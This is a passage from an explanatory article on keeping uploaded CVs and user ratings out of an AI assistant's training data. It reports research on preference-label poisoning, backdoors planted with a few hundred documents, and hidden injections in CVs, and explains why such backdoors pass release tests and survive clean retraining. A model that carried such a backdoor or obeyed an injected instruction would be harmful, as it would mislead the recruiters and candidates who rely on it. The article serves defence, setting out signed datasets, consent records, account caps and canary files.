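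The attack's effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but it is much weaker than the 51% to 65% reported with KTO for the same made-up animal.

The researchers did all of this on their own computers. They also showed that the prompts could make GPT-5 produce the false reply in 43% of trials, but they did not train GPT-5 on the ratings. Commercial providers may remove suspicious feedback or limit each user's contribution, and the study couldn't test those safeguards.

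People who can change existing labels may have more influence than people who can only add their own. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds preference data may need a large amount of it. It also cites a 2026 method that corrupts training by reversing a small, carefully selected set of labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference labels affect a model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. Still, an operator should guard the labelling queue at least as carefully as the public rating button.

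### Exclusion and a signed list

Two official documents describe how operators can protect training data. *AI Data Security* (2025) is a guide by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that ETSI first published in April 2025 as the specification TS 104 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Neither document requires a company to exclude all uploads from training, but both include most of the measures a company would need to do so.

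The ETSI standard requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls that enforce least privilege. Training data that isn't public may exist only in those environments. For the recruiter's company, this means the account running a training job should have no permission to open the upload folder, the logs or the ticket system. As with search indexes, a tag on the file can't replace this restriction.

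If the company does want to train on some uploads, the approval could work like this:

1. An employee proposes a dataset and records its purpose, the source of each item and the consent that covers it.
2. A named approver reviews the dataset and signs a list that contains a hash of every item.
3. A separate copying job moves those items, and nothing else, into the training store.
4. The training job checks the signature and the hashes before it starts, and stops if either check fails.
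5. The software records which model version came from which list.

The copying job is the weak point because it needs access to both the protected uploads and the training store. It should accept only a signed list, and developers should not be able to run it with their own list.

The NSA guide recommends digital signatures for data used in training, fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version. It also recommends a signed record that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If the database fails its certificate check, the company should abort the training run and audit the database.

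Hashes are especially important when a dataset lists the locations of files instead of containing the files. According to the NSA guide, an attacker could spend about $60 on expired domains that one public collection of web images still pointed to, and gain enough control over the collection to poison it. A list of files in a shared company folder has a similar weakness, since someone can replace a CV after the approver has seen it.

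A permanent record seems to conflict with a candidate's request to delete their data. The company can avoid most of the problem by storing the CVs elsewhere and keeping only identifiers, hashes and decisions in the record. It can then delete a CV and still know which models were trained on it.

### Consent for each item

A person who uploads someone else's CV may have no right to consent on the candidate's behalf. A recruiter can tick a box that lets the company train on their conversations, but those conversations may contain the addresses and employment histories of 50 other people, whose consent a single account-level setting doesn't record.

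For each item, the operator should record who agreed, to which use, when, and under which version of the terms. If the operator doesn't know who wrote an item or whose data it contains, it stays out of the training data. Consent to store a CV for future vacancies doesn't cover training, because the candidate may be happy for recruiters to find it but not for a model to be trained on it.

A thumbs-down rating needs similar care. The operator can count the rating without saving the CV, or ask the recruiter separately for permission to use the conversation. Even if the recruiter agrees, the software can remove the CV before the operator uses the conversation. Without the CV, an engineer can't check whether the low rating was justified, but the operator can reproduce the problem with an invented one.

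Consent solves none of the security problem, of course. An attacker will gladly agree to have a poisoned file included.

### Limiting one account's influence

Data pipelines usually limit an account's influence by capping its share of the dataset. The 250-document study suggests that a fixed cap on the number of items would be safer. In a dataset of 10 million items, a cap of 0.1% per account would allow 10,000 items, 40 times the 250 documents used to plant the gibberish backdoor.

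With a limit of five items per account, an attacker would need 50 accounts to contribute 250 items. That is an obstacle if each account requires a paying employer, but not if anyone can register with an email address. The operator can also apply the limit to whole organisations and remove near-identical documents. An honest recruitment agency would also lose most of its influence on the model, but that seems acceptable.

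An operator shouldn't count on extra clean data as a defence against poisoning, though it can improve a model for other reasons. Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold with little effect, and in *LLM Hypnosis* 10,000 clean examples didn't neutralise 100 poisoned ones. The NSA guide also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are only a few, but its advice dates from May 2025 and these results came later that year.

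Filtering can still help when the attacker has only a limited number of poisoned documents. If a filter catches 95% of 250 poisoned documents, 12 or 13 remain, well below the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who can upload 5,000 would still get 250 through. These figures assume the filter misses documents at random, but an attacker would try to make them all look harmless in the same way.

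*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training data instead of only filtering it. Rewording could break a pattern that depends on exact phrases. But a faithful rewrite of a CV would keep its false claims and the candidate's private history, so rewriting uploads can't replace excluding them.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from one person. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one account's data. A training method *M* satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results *S*,

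P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*)

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including one account can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. This limits both memorisation and poisoning by that account. For 100 cooperating accounts, however, the factor becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no practical limit at all. The NSA guide lists differential privacy as an option, but warns that it involves a trade-off with accuracy and that privacy techniques can be expensive to compute.

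### What to look for in a provider's terms

A company that rents its model also sends every CV to the provider, so the company's own storage rules don't cover everywhere the CV goes. The ETSI standard requires operators to tell users how their data will be used, including whether anyone will retrain a model on it and whether employees or partners will review it. An outside developer must give the operator this information. These rules require only disclosure, so a provider could comply with them and still train on every upload.

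A statement that a provider doesn't train on customer data by default is a good start, but it may leave several questions open:

| Question | Why it matters to the recruiter's company |
|---|---|
| Which accounts does the promise cover? | A recruiter may paste a CV into a personal account, where consumer terms apply instead of the company's contract |
| Does sending feedback change the rules? | A thumbs-down might give the provider permission to use the whole conversation, including the attached CV |
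| What happens when a safety check flags a file? | The provider might keep it longer, show it to reviewers or use it to improve its detectors |
| Does "training" include evaluation and labelling? | People may read or reuse the CV even if no model learns from it |
| How long do copies remain? | A file that the provider keeps for investigation could later come under a different rule |

An exception for safety review can be reasonable, because safety teams need real injections, such as a CV with a hidden instruction, to train detectors. Training a detector to classify that CV as malicious is also much safer than training an assistant on the reply the CV produced. But the CV may contain a real candidate's address, so the provider should remove personal details or use an imitation instead.

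The company should check the terms for the exact product and type of account it uses, and keep a dated copy. If the terms allow training on rated conversations, it can also hide the feedback button in its own software.

### Testing before release

Testing a finished model is a poor substitute for knowing what data it was trained on. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would almost certainly approve them.

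Inspecting a sample of the data has a similar problem. Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones. If a reviewer reads 1,000 documents at random, the chance of coming across at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 12,000 documents.

Tests are better at finding failures the operator can anticipate. Before each release, the recruiter's company can score the same CVs with and without common injections, then compare the results with the previous version's. If injections work better than before, developers may have trained on manipulated scores. The ETSI standard requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback, and recommends treating a major update as a new model that needs new security tests.

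The operator can also put an invented CV with a unique reference number in each store that training must not use. Before a training run, software searches the approved dataset for those numbers. A match proves that something has leaked and identifies the store. Finding no match doesn't prove that nothing leaked, since the dataset could contain real CVs from the same store but not the invented one.

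### Why removal is harder than exclusion

Deleting a CV from a database removes a record. A trained model has no equivalent record, because the CV has slightly changed a large number of weights that also depend on everything else the model learned. In a simple form of training, each step works like this:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on the current examples. It depends on both the examples and the weights before the change. If the CV changed the weights in step 1,000, it also slightly changed every later gradient, so subtracting the original change doesn't produce the model that would have existed without the CV.

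To get a model that never learned from the CV, a developer has to go back to a version from before the CV was used and repeat the later training without it. Researchers have developed faster methods, known as unlearning, meant to suppress a particular piece of knowledge. But a model that no longer repeats an address when asked directly may still reveal it in answer to a different question, so a developer can't easily prove that the removal worked.

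Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. It weakened the language-switching backdoor in the 250-document study but left the agent backdoors largely intact. *Be Kind, Rewrite* also cites earlier work in which backdoors persisted through safety training.

How much training a company has to repeat after finding a poisoned upload depends on its records. Suppose it updates its assistant every month, starting from the previous month's model, and discovers in July that a poisoned CV entered the March dataset. The versions from March to July are all suspect. If the company kept the February model and the signed list for each month, it can restore that model at once, remove the CV and everything else from the same account, and repeat five updates. Without the lists, it won't know whether the February model was clean.

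The ETSI standard requires operators to have a recovery plan and recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. The records should also cover models trained on another model's answers. If developers used the April assistant to write examples for a smaller model, the smaller model may have inherited the problem even though the CV was not in its training data.
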